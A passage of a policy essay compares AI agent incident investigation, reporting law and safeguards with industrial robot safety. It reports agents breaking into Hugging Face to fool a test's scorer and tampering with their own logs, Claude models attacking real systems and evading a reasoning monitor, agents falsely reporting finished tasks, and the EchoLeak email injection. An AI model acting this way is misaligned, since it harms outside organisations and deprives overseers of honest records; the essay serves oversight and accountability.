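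Two weeks later, investigators revealed that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but someone would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had grown. Arnold and Llerena object that regulators need reports to find out whether there was deception or increased risk, so the law should not require a developer to establish these before reporting. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and has since asked the state for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

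A duty to report near misses might have helped earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. There was also a warning sign before a robot killed an American worker in October 1986. The same robot had knocked him down ten months earlier.

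Two bills in Congress would cover some near misses. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* counts any event that materially raises the risk to life, health or property as a safety incident, but it would leave reporting voluntary. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, PYMNTS reported. PolicyRisk describes what appears to be the same bill, H.R. 9477. The department could issue subpoenas and fine a company up to $2 million a day for each violation. Material created only for a report could not be used in a case against the developer, which should make companies more candid, though a plaintiff could presumably still demand the original logs.

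If countries collect reports in different formats, investigators will find it hard to compare them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents Monitor and a Common Reporting Framework, and the European Commission wants the EU's approach to be consistent with both.

### Who investigates

The closest thing so far to an outside accident investigation is METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, and Redwood Research is an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. *OpenAI,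 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports these terms and notes that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents.

Even this short inquiry changed the explanation of the attack. The investigators found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for a cybersecurity test worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but the investigators found that they could already produce an answer to any task. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive.

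METR has to negotiate access with each developer. NIOSH also needed the employer's cooperation in 1984, and its team spent only two days at the plant. But the visit was part of a continuing study of similar deaths that NIOSH was using to identify and rank the factors that put workers at risk.

Anthropic's experience shows why a developer's first account may need outside checking. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, described three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident that the search had missed. A further scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

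Anthropic also revised its initial explanation, which was that the models apparently attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. Researchers then reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real. It mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

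METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of all the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour under investigation. Ideally, they could also remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

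The National Transportation Safety Board, a permanent agency, investigates American air accidents and can demand evidence without an airline's permission. AI has no equivalent agency. Pustozerova and colleagues also point to European aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and generally protect the people who report. But they warn that someone could attack a company just to make it reveal confidential information in the resulting report.

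### The records an investigator would need

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the agent in the earlier example deleted 400 patients' scans. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) proposed a method for such cases in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Applied to the hospital, it would require records from at least three organisations:

| Record | What it could show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
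| Log of the agent's actions | What it deleted, when and with which tool | Software company |
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether anyone told it to keep the scans | Hospital and software company |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it overlooked such an instruction or overrode it | Model developer or software company |
| Exact model version and change log | Whether a recent update introduced the fault | Model developer |
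| Permissions and the account it used | Why it was able to delete the originals | Hospital |

Public incident databases, including the OECD's monitor, rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they seldom contain these records. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft's Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. But its public notices did not explain why the model had followed the instructions, so outsiders could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

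The records may also disappear. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. In the hospital example, a patient's cancer goes unnoticed for months, so even a log kept for the EU's six-month minimum could be deleted before anyone looked for it.

A surviving log may be wrong. The Hugging Face agents altered their logs, and an agent's own account of its work can be unreliable even without an attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and control of their own virtual computers, and had twenty researchers test them for two weeks. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

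An investigator would therefore want a second log that the agent could not edit. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that both the company deploying an agent and the companies providing its tools could keep logs. For example, a storage service's list of deleted files would let the investigator check the agent's account of what it deleted.

### From voluntary standard to legal yardstick

R15.06 eventually described a safe robot cell in enough detail for an engineer to build and test one. Agent standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative that prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security. ISO and its partner body, the IEC, have published one document on making AI systems controllable from outside and another on human oversight. The document on controllability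 allows for a controller that is not a person, because many changes inside an AI system happen too fast for a person to follow.

Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. An agent standard as specific as R15.06 might require an agent to stop within one second of losing access, or to leave protected files untouched in 1,000 attempts to make it delete them.

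Even a general standard can gain legal force. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they align with recognised standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO 42001. The standards remain voluntary, but a plaintiff or a state official can compare a company's conduct with what it published.

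Courts could also use a standard for AI agents as evidence of reasonable design, as they have used R15.06. But if the standard mostly requires documented procedures, a company could comply with it and still sell an agent that deletes the wrong files.

### Robot safeguards and agent safeguards

Limits on what an agent can access are like the fence around a robot. The hospital could let its agent read the scans but not delete them, or give it access to a single folder. People leave gaps in these limits, as they do in fences. In all four Anthropic incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. An outside partner had built all the tests involved, much as robot buyers often built their own cells. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it now sets requirements for partners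 that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

AI agents usually rely on human approval where a robot would have an interlocked gate, but approval is a weaker safeguard. An interlock stops the robot even if the worker isn't paying attention, while a person who approves an agent's actions all day may stop reading them. Pustozerova and colleagues describe someone pressing "approve" on code that makes private data public.

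The number of actions makes this worse. The Hugging Face agents took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, nearly five a minute. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 293 hours, more than seven working weeks.

Like a light curtain, an automatic monitor can keep up. But a light curtain responds only to a broken beam, whereas some AI monitors read the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that do this on its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to judge that no real system was at risk. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

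An operator can stop an agent by shutting it down or revoking its passwords and access keys. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents, but it did not know they were attacking anyone. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. A sudden stop can also cause harm, as it did with robot arms that sank when they lost power. An agent halted while moving patients' records might leave some records missing from both the old location and the new one.

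Two measures for AI agents resemble the slow speed used for teaching a robot. Limiting how many actions an agent can take per minute gives people time to react, and releasing the agent to a few customers first reduces the number of people a fault can hurt. Neither reliably protects outsiders during testing. Robot standards required the arm to move slowly during the most dangerous work, but AI developers often switch off safeguards when they test a model's hacking abilities.

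The comparison also fails in more basic ways. A robot cell keeps people out of a known space, and the arm can do its whole job inside that space. An agent is useful because it can work across email, websites and other companies' systems, so restrictions tight enough to rule out harm would also rule out much of its work. An agent can also create danger by combining parts that are safe separately. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that every model in a group of agents may work as intended while their interactions create the danger.

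Unlike a robot, an agent that cannot complete a task may try another route. The Hugging Face agents exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the hardest 22 percent of the test, some of which may have been impossible. Blocking an agent's intended route can therefore make it more likely to find an unintended one, so engineers have to consider the task as well as the barrier. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could also change their own instructions.

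Frequent updates are another problem. A robot cell typically stayed the same for years, but a developer may update an agent's model every few weeks, and each update can change what the agent does with the same permissions. Someone would have to repeat the safety tests after each update, and a standard revised as slowly as R15.06 could not refer to particular models.

### Changes without a lawsuit

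Some developers have held back work without a court or regulator requiring it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed a safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). But the pause came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was already facing questions from legislators.

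After a competitor's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. It then hardened its test environments, improved its monitoring and added tests for the behaviour it had found, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It had announced many of these changes by 31 August, a month before the first of the San Francisco suits over the Hugging Face attack, so those suits cannot have caused them. The general threat of being sued may have contributed, as it may have to robot safety measures. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their records.

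Both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI had not acted on the earlier warnings. These cases show that a developer can change course faster than a court could force it to, but they give little reason to expect the same from a company that has not been publicly embarrassed.

It is also hard to tell how much safer the models have become. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this test, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for real systems.
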